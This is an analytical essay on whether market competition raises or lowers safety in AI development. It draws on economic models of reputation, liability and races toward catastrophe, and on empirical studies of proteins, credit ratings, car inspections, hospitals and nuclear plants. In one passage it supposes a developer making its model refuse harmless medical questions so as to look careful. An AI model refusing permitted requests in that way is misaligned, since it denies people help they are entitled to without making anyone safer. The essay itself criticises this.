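Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argued that competition for customers can eliminate the premium. In the example, all firms charge 10.4, just enough to keep them honest, until one cuts its price to 10.2 for a single period. Shapiro assumed that buyers would take such a price as a sign of poor quality and stay away, but Kranton pointed out that they would often be wrong. Cheating saves 4 per unit whatever the current price, and firms refrain from it to protect their profit on future sales. If the price cut brings in customers who stay, the firm has more future sales to protect, and its promise of quality is as believable as before. Sensible buyers therefore accept the offer. Since every firm can do the same, the price of 10.4 doesn't last, and when prices stay below it, no firm has enough reason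 to stay safe.

This happens only if enough of the new customers stay to make up for the lost margin. The price cut also must not make customer numbers more erratic, because a firm gains more by cheating when it has unusually many customers. In Kranton's formula, a firm that sometimes has twice its average number of customers needs twice the margin, 0.8 instead of 0.4. That may be a problem in AI, where a model that briefly tops the rankings could attract a rush of users who leave when the next one comes out.

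Kranton concluded that industry self-regulation or limits on entry may raise quality, and gave medieval guilds as an example. German butchers' guilds banned members from adding flour to lard, and guilds also restricted working hours and the number of apprentices. Such restrictions also protect incomes. American doctors' average real incomes more than doubled in the early twentieth century as their association tightened entry to the profession, so an industry's claim that it needs protection to maintain quality deserves some suspicion.

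Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, reached the opposite conclusion about rivals. In this model, even careful firms sometimes fail, and some firms are never careful. When a monopolist has done well for years, its customers become convinced that it is careful, so they blame a failure on bad luck and keep buying. The monopolist can then relax, and it stops making a high effort. With rivals, customers compare a firm with the others they could use. If some competitors have never failed, customers have reason to leave after a single failure, and that threat keeps firms careful.

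The discipline is harsh because customers also leave careful firms that were unlucky. If careful firms avoid a failure in 95% of periods, about 40% of them will have lost their customers after ten periods. The discipline also depends on customers having a better firm to switch to, and they may see little point in moving when every leading developer has had a public failure. Hörner describes other equilibria in which customers forgive a failure if the firm lowers its price enough, which seems closer to how people treat software.

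Much of the disagreement between Hörner's and Kranton's models is about what buyers infer from a low price. In Hörner's model, prices are already so low that a firm charging any less would have no reason to stay careful, so customers rightly avoid it. In Kranton's, a firm can charge less and still intend to stay careful. AI prices have fallen steeply without driving customers away, which favours Kranton on this point, though much of the fall came from cheaper computing rather than thinner margins. Hörner's point that customers need an alternative is hard to dispute. Entry by a rival at least as trustworthy should therefore increase what a firm loses when its reputation is damaged, whereas entry that mainly lowers prices is more likely to reduce the value of a good reputation.

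### Liability and the number of firms

If competition weakens reputation as an incentive for safety, courts could compensate by making firms pay for more of the harm their products cause. *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) studies how much liability is best when firms also care about their reputations. Full liability isn't ideal in their model, because customers who expect full compensation become careless with the product. Partial liability can be enough when combined with firms' concern for their reputations.

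When products become closer substitutes, prices fall and a good reputation earns less, so the best level of liability rises. The effect of more firms is harder to predict. Each firm has fewer customers and gains less from its reputation, which calls for more liability. However, a firm with fewer customers may also save less by cutting back on safety, which calls for less. In the working paper (Chen and Hua 2015), both the benefit of a reputation and the savings from cutting back on safety fall as firms enter. In the published version, the savings can rise or fall. The best level of liability may therefore rise with the number of firms over one range and fall over another, so a court or legislature couldn't set it from the number of firms alone.

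Firms may also try to avoid liability through their contracts. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, compared customers who have many accidents with customers who have few. The firm disclaims liability and invests too little in safety when the accident-prone customers gain the most from the product even after their losses, but it accepts liability and invests efficiently when they gain the least. A company that lets an AI agent run large parts of its business might well both gain the most and have the most accidents, which would give developers a reason to disclaim liability.

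### Firms that build on another company's model

Many people use AI through a company that has built its service on someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider invests in safety training that benefits all the agencies, then negotiates a fee with each. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for travellers. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines or damaged reputations but cost the provider nothing directly, so it gains from safety only because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model.

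Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, and it ignores their losses. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with four agencies offering fairly close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains three times as much from reducing its own accident costs as the industry does.

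This result compares competing agencies with an industry that acts as one, so it doesn't show that adding competitors raises safety. An extra competitor also shrinks each agency's sales, which reduces its gain from lowering accident costs. In the same example, going from two agencies to four cuts that gain by 27%, and each agency invests less in safety.

The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. Suppose it captures half the gains through a flat subscription fee, its safety data are moderately useful for the agencies' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's measure), and the agencies still do some safety training themselves. It then collects a quarter as much data as would maximise industry profit. The agencies would benefit from jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately. With enough agencies, however, the provider may invest so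 much that the agencies add nothing themselves.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the providers in this model, so the encouraging result applies mainly to their customers. Tsoy also sketches a case where rival providers exist or threaten to enter, and finds that fees fall while safety investment stays the same. This finding follows largely from the model's assumptions, so it is less useful for judging whether entry affects leading AI firms. The provider has no reputation of its own to lose, launch dates play no role, and lower fees never leave it short of money for testing. Agencies that switch to an open-weight model generally end up with less safety in total, because no provider invests on behalf of them all.

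Making the provider liable does not always increase safety investment. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody changes their investment. New liability increases investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

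The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, whose frequency falls steadily as developers collect more safety data. It excludes catastrophes.

### Harm that the firm never pays for

Reputation and customers' willingness to pay do little to protect people who never chose the product. If a criminal uses an AI model to empty a stranger's bank account, the developer may not lose any customers. Some businesses might avoid a supplier with a bad reputation because they fear embarrassment, but that embarrassment may bear little relation to the size of the harm. Liability could in principle protect these people, provided that they can trace the harm to a particular AI model and win in court. Most of the economic models discussed here also define strict liability on the assumption that the firm can pay damages.

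Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would benefit from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. If the developer has only $10 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, and its expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if the law makes it fully liable. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for all the damage, so its expected loss would be the full $1 billion.

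An entrant with few assets therefore has less reason than the incumbent to be careful about large accidents. Competition can also make the incumbent less careful if it wipes out most of the incumbent's value, because the incumbent then has less to lose. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help with damage that insurers can cover. It would do little about a catastrophe large enough to hit every AI company, in which a rival's mistake could ruin a careful firm too.

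## Models of a race in which all share the danger

Shared danger is harm from one firm's product that also falls on its rivals and on outsiders. Models of AI races that include it often build on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In that paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. More teams can increase the danger, and so can more enmity between them, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other.

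### A small worked race

A simpler race, invented here as an illustration, shows how these pressures work. Each firm splits one unit of resources between speed, s, and safety, 1 − s. Its chance of winning is its share of all the firms' speed. The winner takes a prize worth 1, unless its product causes a disaster, which happens with probability s. If a firm's rivals have a total speed of R, its expected profit is

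s(1 − s) / (s + R)

More speed makes the firm likelier to win but also likelier to ruin its own victory. Profit peaks where a slightly higher s no longer changes it, which happens when (1 − 2s)(s + R) = s(1 − s). With n identical firms, R is (n − 1)s, so the condition becomes n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s, and

s = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

The safety share is therefore 67% with two firms, 60% with three and 56% with five. It never falls below 50%, because below that level the added risk of disaster from extra speed outweighs the firm's better chance of winning. The probability of disaster equals s, so adding a third firm raises it from 33% to 40%.

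Total safety work rises from 1.33 units to 1.80 when the third firm arrives, because the newcomer brings its own resources. That doesn't help in this race, where only the winner's safety share matters. If the three firms had to divide the original two units of resources, each would do 0.40 units of safety work, compared with 0.67 when there were two firms.

So far, a disaster has been no worse for a firm than losing the race. Suppose it also costs every firm an amount D, whoever causes it. The same steps then give s = (n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nD). If D is 1, a disaster costs each firm as much as winning would earn it:

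| Number of firms | Safety share if D = 0 | Safety share if D = 1 | Expected profit per firm if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 57% | 73% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 56% | 71% | −0.14 |

Fear of disaster makes firms more careful, but they still become less careful with each entrant. With four firms in the race, each expects to lose 0.09, so all of them would prefer that nobody raced. No firm gains by dropping out on its own, however, because the other three would still race and cause a disaster with probability 25%, giving the firm that left an expected loss of 0.25.

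### A challenger that catches up

Now suppose D is 0 again, but one of the two firms, the leader, gets four times as much speed as the challenger from the same resources. If the leader puts a share a of its resources into speed and the challenger puts a share b, their expected profits are 4a(1 − a) / (4a + b) and b(1 − b) / (4a + b). Each firm's choice is its best response to the other's when 4a² + 2ab = b and b² + 8ab = 4a, which gives a = 0.234 and b = 0.410. The leader therefore puts 77% of its resources into safety and the challenger 59%.

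The leader wins about 70% of the time even at this modest speed, so it can be careful, while the challenger has to take more risk. When the challenger catches up, both put 67% into safety, which is less than the leader put in before and more than the challenger did. The probability of disaster rises from 29% to 33%. This resembles the escape-competition effect, with the extra effort taken from safety.

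The rise in risk depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If either firm's product could cause one, independently and whether or not it won, the same choices would give a risk of 55% before the challenger caught up and 56% after. A careless challenger would then pose its full risk from the start, and its later improvement in safety would almost offset the decline in the leader's.

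The leading AI companies are close together, so it is also useful to model an entrant joining two equally fast leaders. If the entrant has a quarter of their speed, the leaders' safety share falls from 67% to 64%, and the entrant's is 54%. The probability of disaster rises from 33% to 38%, compared with 40% if the entrant is as fast as the leaders. A slow entrant therefore adds most of the risk that a fast one would, partly because it has the lowest safety share of the three and still wins 14% of the time.

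### Whether more rivals are worse than two

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put less of it into safety and more into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

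Their model also has a critical market size like the one in the table. Firms expect to gain from AGI below that size, while above it they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

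In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous if the number is above that size. New investment in AI could therefore raise or lower safety depending on the number of serious competitors, and the critical size is hard to estimate for a real market.

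The result about dividing resources depends on a fixed pool of resources. This assumption is more realistic for experienced researchers and, in the short run, for advanced chips than for funding, which new entrants have increased.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of players. In its model, loosening restrictions makes a player's technology stronger, but loosening them past some unknown level destroys everyone. Whether this happens depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Adding a second player creates the danger, but each additional player after that reduces it.

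Suppose that a catastrophe is ten times as bad for each player as winning is good, and that doubling a technology's strength multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by eight. Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% probability of catastrophe with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is also an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing from restraint if someone else has already exposed everyone to the maximum danger.

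The small race gives the opposite result because a firm's extra speed there is dangerous only if that firm wins. As rivals join, each firm becomes less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own speed. In Polborn's model, the least careful player endangers everyone whether it wins or loses, so adding rivals doesn't reduce this worry. It does reduce the benefit of cutting corners, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat many rivals than one.

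AI fits Polborn's assumption better in one respect, since a dangerous model doesn't have to lead the market to cause harm. But Polborn also assumes that one unknown threshold applies to all players, so five equally reckless firms are no more dangerous than one. If each firm's model can fail in its own way, every entrant adds a possible source of disaster, and that added risk could outweigh the extra care.

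Who enters also matters in Polborn's model, because the player most eager to win determines how careful everyone is. A single very eager entrant can therefore make the others less careful. Adding a third player who values winning as much as the other two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 6.7% to 6.1%, but adding one who values winning twice as much raises it to 11.1%. The model gives no general reason to expect entrants to be more eager than incumbents.

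### Firms that would slow down if their rivals did

In the small race, firms choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. The risk may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

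A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain pacing, which means moving only as fast as safety knowledge does.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
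- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival draws level. If the leader expects the rival to pace once they are level, it does better to slow down. Whether the leader races or slows down therefore depends on how it expects the rival to behave later. If safety knowledge is too far behind, however, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

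The formulas also imply that fiercer rivalry can help sustain pacing. When each firm's progress does more damage to the other, both gain less from racing together, so a smaller danger is enough. For example, if the hazard is constant once firms go beyond safety knowledge, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first boundary from 0.5 to 0.25.

Pacing works only if each firm quickly sees when the other speeds up. A firm that can hide its progress for six months when g is 0.5 gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle case, pacing can break down if the delay is long enough. This is a problem in AI because the leading companies' in-house models are more capable than the ones they release.

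Information has the opposite effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each team chooses only once and so can't use what it knows about rivals to reward restraint or respond when one speeds up. Frontier firms can adjust their plans from month to month, so the model with repeated choices is probably the better guide on this point. But that model has only two firms, and it treats safety knowledge as arriving from outside them, so it covers delay but not how much safety research firms fund.

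An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. At that limit, a firm would stop if its rival did, so either firm can end the race by stopping first. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

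Disaster is more likely when firms doubt that their rivals will stop. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium in which they race ends in disaster, and if trust is low enough, these are the only equilibria. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about the rival doesn't always help, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. An entrant with no record of restraint could therefore make established firms less willing to stop, even if it would have stopped once they did.

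Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a shared risk of ruin gives competitors no reason to wait. Tan models two states racing for AGI. If ruin is equally likely and equally bad for a state whether it moves first or second, the loss cancels out of its decision. The state then compares only winning everything with getting almost nothing, and races even when its expected gain is negative.

The loss cancels only if waiting doesn't reduce the chance of ruin. In the small race, putting more into safety does reduce that chance, so two firms raise their safety share from 67% to 80% when each loses 1 in a disaster. According to Tan, waiting would become worthwhile if the loser kept something of value or if whoever caused the ruin bore enough of the loss. Companies already meet the first condition more often than states in a winner-take-all race, because a company that comes second can still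 have a profitable business.

Competition can even make firms launch later than they would if they coordinated. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch now or test privately and launch later. A launch reveals whether the technology is safe. If the two systems are similar and private tests are unreliable, each firm wants the other to launch first and take the risk.

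A large advantage for the first to launch has the opposite effect and can make both firms launch too early. For a given advantage, firms tend to rush when the technology is likely to be safe and to wait for each other when the risk is higher. When the risk is higher still, neither launches early, whether they compete or coordinate. In the model, firms can withdraw an unsafe product after learning from an accident, so the model suits fixable faults better than catastrophes that nobody survives.

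### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three AI companies. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5%. When the companies compete, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and they finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint profit would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%.

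In Gan's model, a month's delay is worthwhile under the common rule if it reduces cumulative hazard, the risk added up over the whole period, by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because a company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

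The contest's share of the total risk is less clear, because it depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it adds responds much more strongly to the prize.

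These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would put 50% into capability research. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second. Surveys of AI researchers give a median probability of catastrophe of only 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, but if the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no contest of any strength reproduces the 50% share for capability research.

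The 69 months also depend on an extreme rule, under which companies put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the best result is a 30-month race with a 47% probability of catastrophe. Even that benefit requires safety research to keep producing useful knowledge during the delay. If it doesn't, going slower would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

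Companies that finish later may still get part of the prize. In Gan's main case, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest is half as sensitive to arrival dates, a year's head start multiplies those odds by about 1.6, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Customers who can easily switch to a later and better model would therefore make the race safer, because a company would lose less by coming second.

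In Gan's model, entry raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that each company accounts for a smaller share of the industry's hazard as others join. If each company's hazard stays the same instead, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three companies and weakens after that, which partly supports Polborn. Total risk still rises up to five companies, because each added company is another possible source of catastrophe.

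Gan also finds that full and immediate sharing of discoveries would end the race. If every company publishes its capability research immediately, none can get ahead, and each company's work adds to a danger that the company itself faces in full. Companies then slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, they publish late and keep some research private, and either practice gives them a reason to race again. For the same reasons, releasing an open-weight model is only a partial step toward full sharing. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

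### How rivals respond to one firm's restraint

If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level the common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it applied to all three. Gan also doubts that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

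Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The two papers mostly agree on the direction of the rivals' response, while Gan's result concerns its size. How optimistic one should be probably depends largely on the number of firms.

In the small race, one firm's restraint has less effect when there are more firms, because the others still have each other to beat. If one of two evenly matched firms commits to a safety share of 80%, the other raises its own from 67% to 71%, and the probability of disaster falls from 33% to 25%. That is 60% of the improvement they would achieve if both went to 80%. With three firms, the other two raise their shares only from 60% to 62%, and the improvement is 30% of what all three would achieve at 80%.

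In Gan's model, rivals may also speed up when one company slows down slightly. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company is worth without it. With two companies, the rival always slows down too. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times that value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Entry therefore makes restraint less likely to spread.

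In the two-firm race, a firm profits from raising its own safety only up to a point. Moving alone from 67% safety to 72% raises its expected profit slightly, from 0.333 to 0.337, because the rival slows down as well, but moving to 80% lowers it to 0.327. The firm must also be unable to reverse the move, because once the rival has slowed down, the firm would gain by speeding up again.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a publicly funded entrant could make such a commitment, and that a project designed to put safety first would encourage private firms to be more cautious. Suppose that, in the small race, a public project competes against two private firms, works four times as fast as they do, and puts 90% of its resources into safety. The probability of disaster falls from 33% to 30%, because the project wins a third of the time and is much safer when it does. But instead of becoming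 more cautious, the private firms cut the share of resources they put into safety from 67% to 60%, because they have another rival to beat.

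## Statistical studies of quality when rivals enter

In the models, competition can raise or lower safety depending on what buyers can see, how far prices fall and how much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Economists have measured how competition changed quality in several industries that differ in these ways. Most could observe only the quality of the finished product, but a few also observed the time spent on it.

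### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets the most credit. Teams work in secret, so each must decide how long to keep improving its result without knowing whether a rival is about to publish. An AI company with a nearly finished model faces much the same choice. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each one fits the experimental data.

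The researchers predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from. About 10% of proteins with high potential (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) were in a documented race, compared with 6% of those with low potential (the 10th percentile). Scientists finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom quarter.

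Allowing for size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remained among structures by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't fully explain the result.

Structural-genomics groups provide a better check. These were publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only about a fifth of their structures in journals and had little reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, by about 0.26 standard deviations, but other scientists' quality fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more. Competition accounts for that extra 0.4 if the groups' own decline is entirely due to difficulty, and for more if they also raced a little.

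The most direct comparison gives the weakest evidence. Teams that were in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their work was of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the fear of a rival, which recorded races capture poorly. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the estimated loss of quality from the extra competition was about 0.2 standard deviations. Taken literally, this means that going from no chance of a race to certainty lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either recorded races miss most of the competition that scientists feel, or human proteins differ in some other way.

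A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was very probably working on it, and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17 and scored 3.4% lower on planned quality checks. Their scores for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones were 5% to 10% lower. A survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most other fields.

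The scientists were answering about imaginary projects, and may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Still, they said they would give up about a third of their time but very few of the items on their checklist. If AI companies respond in the same way, a list of the tests they ran before a release would reveal little about the effect of competition, and the dates when testing began and ended would reveal more.

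Later teams often repeated the rushed work. Hill and Stein estimate that this eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the best version of a structure took an average of four years to appear. They put the cost of the repeated work since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. AI developers can also repair a model after release, usually much faster, but a repair doesn't undo harm the model has already caused.

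### A third agency in the credit-rating market

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely companies are to repay their debts, from AAA down to D. Companies pay for their own ratings and want high ones, but the investors who use the ratings for free want them to be accurate. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this market until Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

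*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares how the incumbents responded across industries, since Fitch grew faster in some than in others. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the incumbents' ratings were higher by the equivalent of raising one company in five by one step. With controls for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, the figure was one in nine.

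The ratings also became less informative. In one calculation, where Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, the ratio was only 2.2. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that a good reputation became less valuable to rating agencies, in a market where investors might not discover an inaccurate rating for years.

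The main weakness of Becker and Milbourn's study is that Fitch didn't expand at random. They found no sign that it grew faster in booming industries or in those where defaults were harder to predict. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. This directly challenges the claim that competition made ratings more generous, but is less of a challenge to the finding that ratings became worse at predicting default.

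Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn's finding that competition makes ratings more generous. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) summarises a study of 26 countries by Hung, Kraft, Wang and Yu, who found that S&P and Moody's rated more strictly where they had more of the market. In 2007, American regulators officially recognised two Japanese agencies, and S&P lost market share in Japan. Its ratings of Japanese companies then rose relative to its ratings of companies elsewhere in the region.

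Stricter ratings weren't always better, though. Hung and her co-authors found that agencies with more market power missed fewer defaults but gave more false warnings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, agencies lowered their ratings and gave more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share and the incumbents had more reputation to protect. An AI developer in that position might make its model refuse harmless medical questions, which would look careful without making anyone safer.

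A new agency can also improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been the only agency in that market.

### Vehicle inspectors who compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. A garage that fails a car may lose a customer who also pays for servicing and repairs, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the driver chooses. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. The effect was greater for cars whose results were easier to manipulate.

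New garages became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did. The new garages had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with an introductory discount because the state restricted prices. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less inclined to relax their standards.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, report that in New York an extra rival garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 93%. They argue that New York already had so much competition that one more garage made little difference. They found a much larger effect in Chile, where a single company served about half of the local markets they studied.

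The Chilean government decides when a new inspection company may enter a market. Using 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, Barahona and colleagues found that entry raised the pass rate at incumbents by nearly 10 percentage points. For the pollution test alone, the pass rate rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the failure rate roughly halved. The increase was largest when a monopolist faced its first rival, and further entrants added little.

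Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new company opened. The incumbents had about a year's notice of its entry, and Barahona and colleagues think the incumbents were building a reputation for easy passes. If so, the threat of entry lowered standards before any customer could switch to the new company.

Two competing inspection companies share the same pool of drivers whether both are strict or both are lenient, but leniency puts their licences at risk, so both would do better if both were strict. In Barahona and colleagues' model, each company is strict if it expects the other to be, but in practice the companies failed to coordinate on strictness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI firms can fail to coordinate in the same way.

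Air pollution rose by about 20% after entry, according to the same study. This estimate is less reliable than the one for pass rates, because the government mostly added companies where the number of cars was growing, and the extra cars could have raised pollution on their own. The pass-rate estimate follows the same cars at the same companies, so growth in traffic is less likely to distort it.

Incumbents became about as lenient in safety checks as in pollution tests, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. Drivers may notice failing brakes and repair them even if they have a certificate, but they have much less reason to fix a car that pollutes.

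### English hospitals with and without fixed prices

During the 1990s, England's National Health Service made its hospitals compete for contracts with local public agencies, which bargained over prices. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, compared death rates after heart attacks across places and years and found that quality appeared to be worse where competition was stronger. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) reached the same conclusion.

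The government reintroduced competition in 2006 under new rules that let patients choose their hospital and gave them information about quality and waiting times, while the government set the price of each type of treatment. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied the effects at 162 hospitals, which together discharged about 11 million patients a year. Patients in places where hospitals could compete more easily were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

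One plausible reason for the change is that once prices were fixed, hospitals had to compete on quality instead. But the reform also gave patients more choice and better information. *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that under the earlier system agencies chose which hospitals to contract with and doctors referred patients to them. Comparing the two periods therefore can't separate the effect of fixed prices from the effects of patient choice and better information.

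Many studies of English hospitals measure quality by heart-attack deaths. Mordoh (2011) explains that these deaths are relatively common, easy to measure and hard to hide, and that hospitals have less scope to select patients in an emergency. But heart-attack deaths may not reflect the quality of other kinds of care. Colla and colleagues (2014) found that competition reduced heart-attack deaths, had no effect on emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements, and lowered the quality of dementia care.

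### Nuclear plants in competitive electricity markets

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that a serious accident can hurt many people who never bought the product. Hausman (2014) found that American nuclear plants did not become less safe after they moved into competitive electricity markets.

Buyers of electricity can't tell how carefully an owner runs a reactor, so they are unlikely to reward safety directly. But a plant that shuts down because of a fault has nothing to sell, and in a competitive market its owner bears more of that loss. Government inspectors also oversee the plants. AI companies have a similar incentive to prevent failures that interrupt their service, but a model can help a criminal without interrupting the service.

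Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a statistical study to detect a change in their frequency, so the finding is mainly about lesser faults. The finding also concerns a change in how plant owners earn money, whereas a frontier AI company faces rivals who may release a better product next month.

### What sorts the results

| Setting | What the customer or funder wanted | Could price fall? | Did being first matter? | Quality under competition |
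|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Important new results | No price | Yes | Lower |
| Credit ratings | High ratings | Yes | No | Probably lower, but disputed |
| Vehicle inspection | A pass | Little or not at all | No | Lower |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Affordable care | Yes | No | Lower |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good care | No | No | Higher |
| US nuclear plants | Electricity | Yes | No | No worse |

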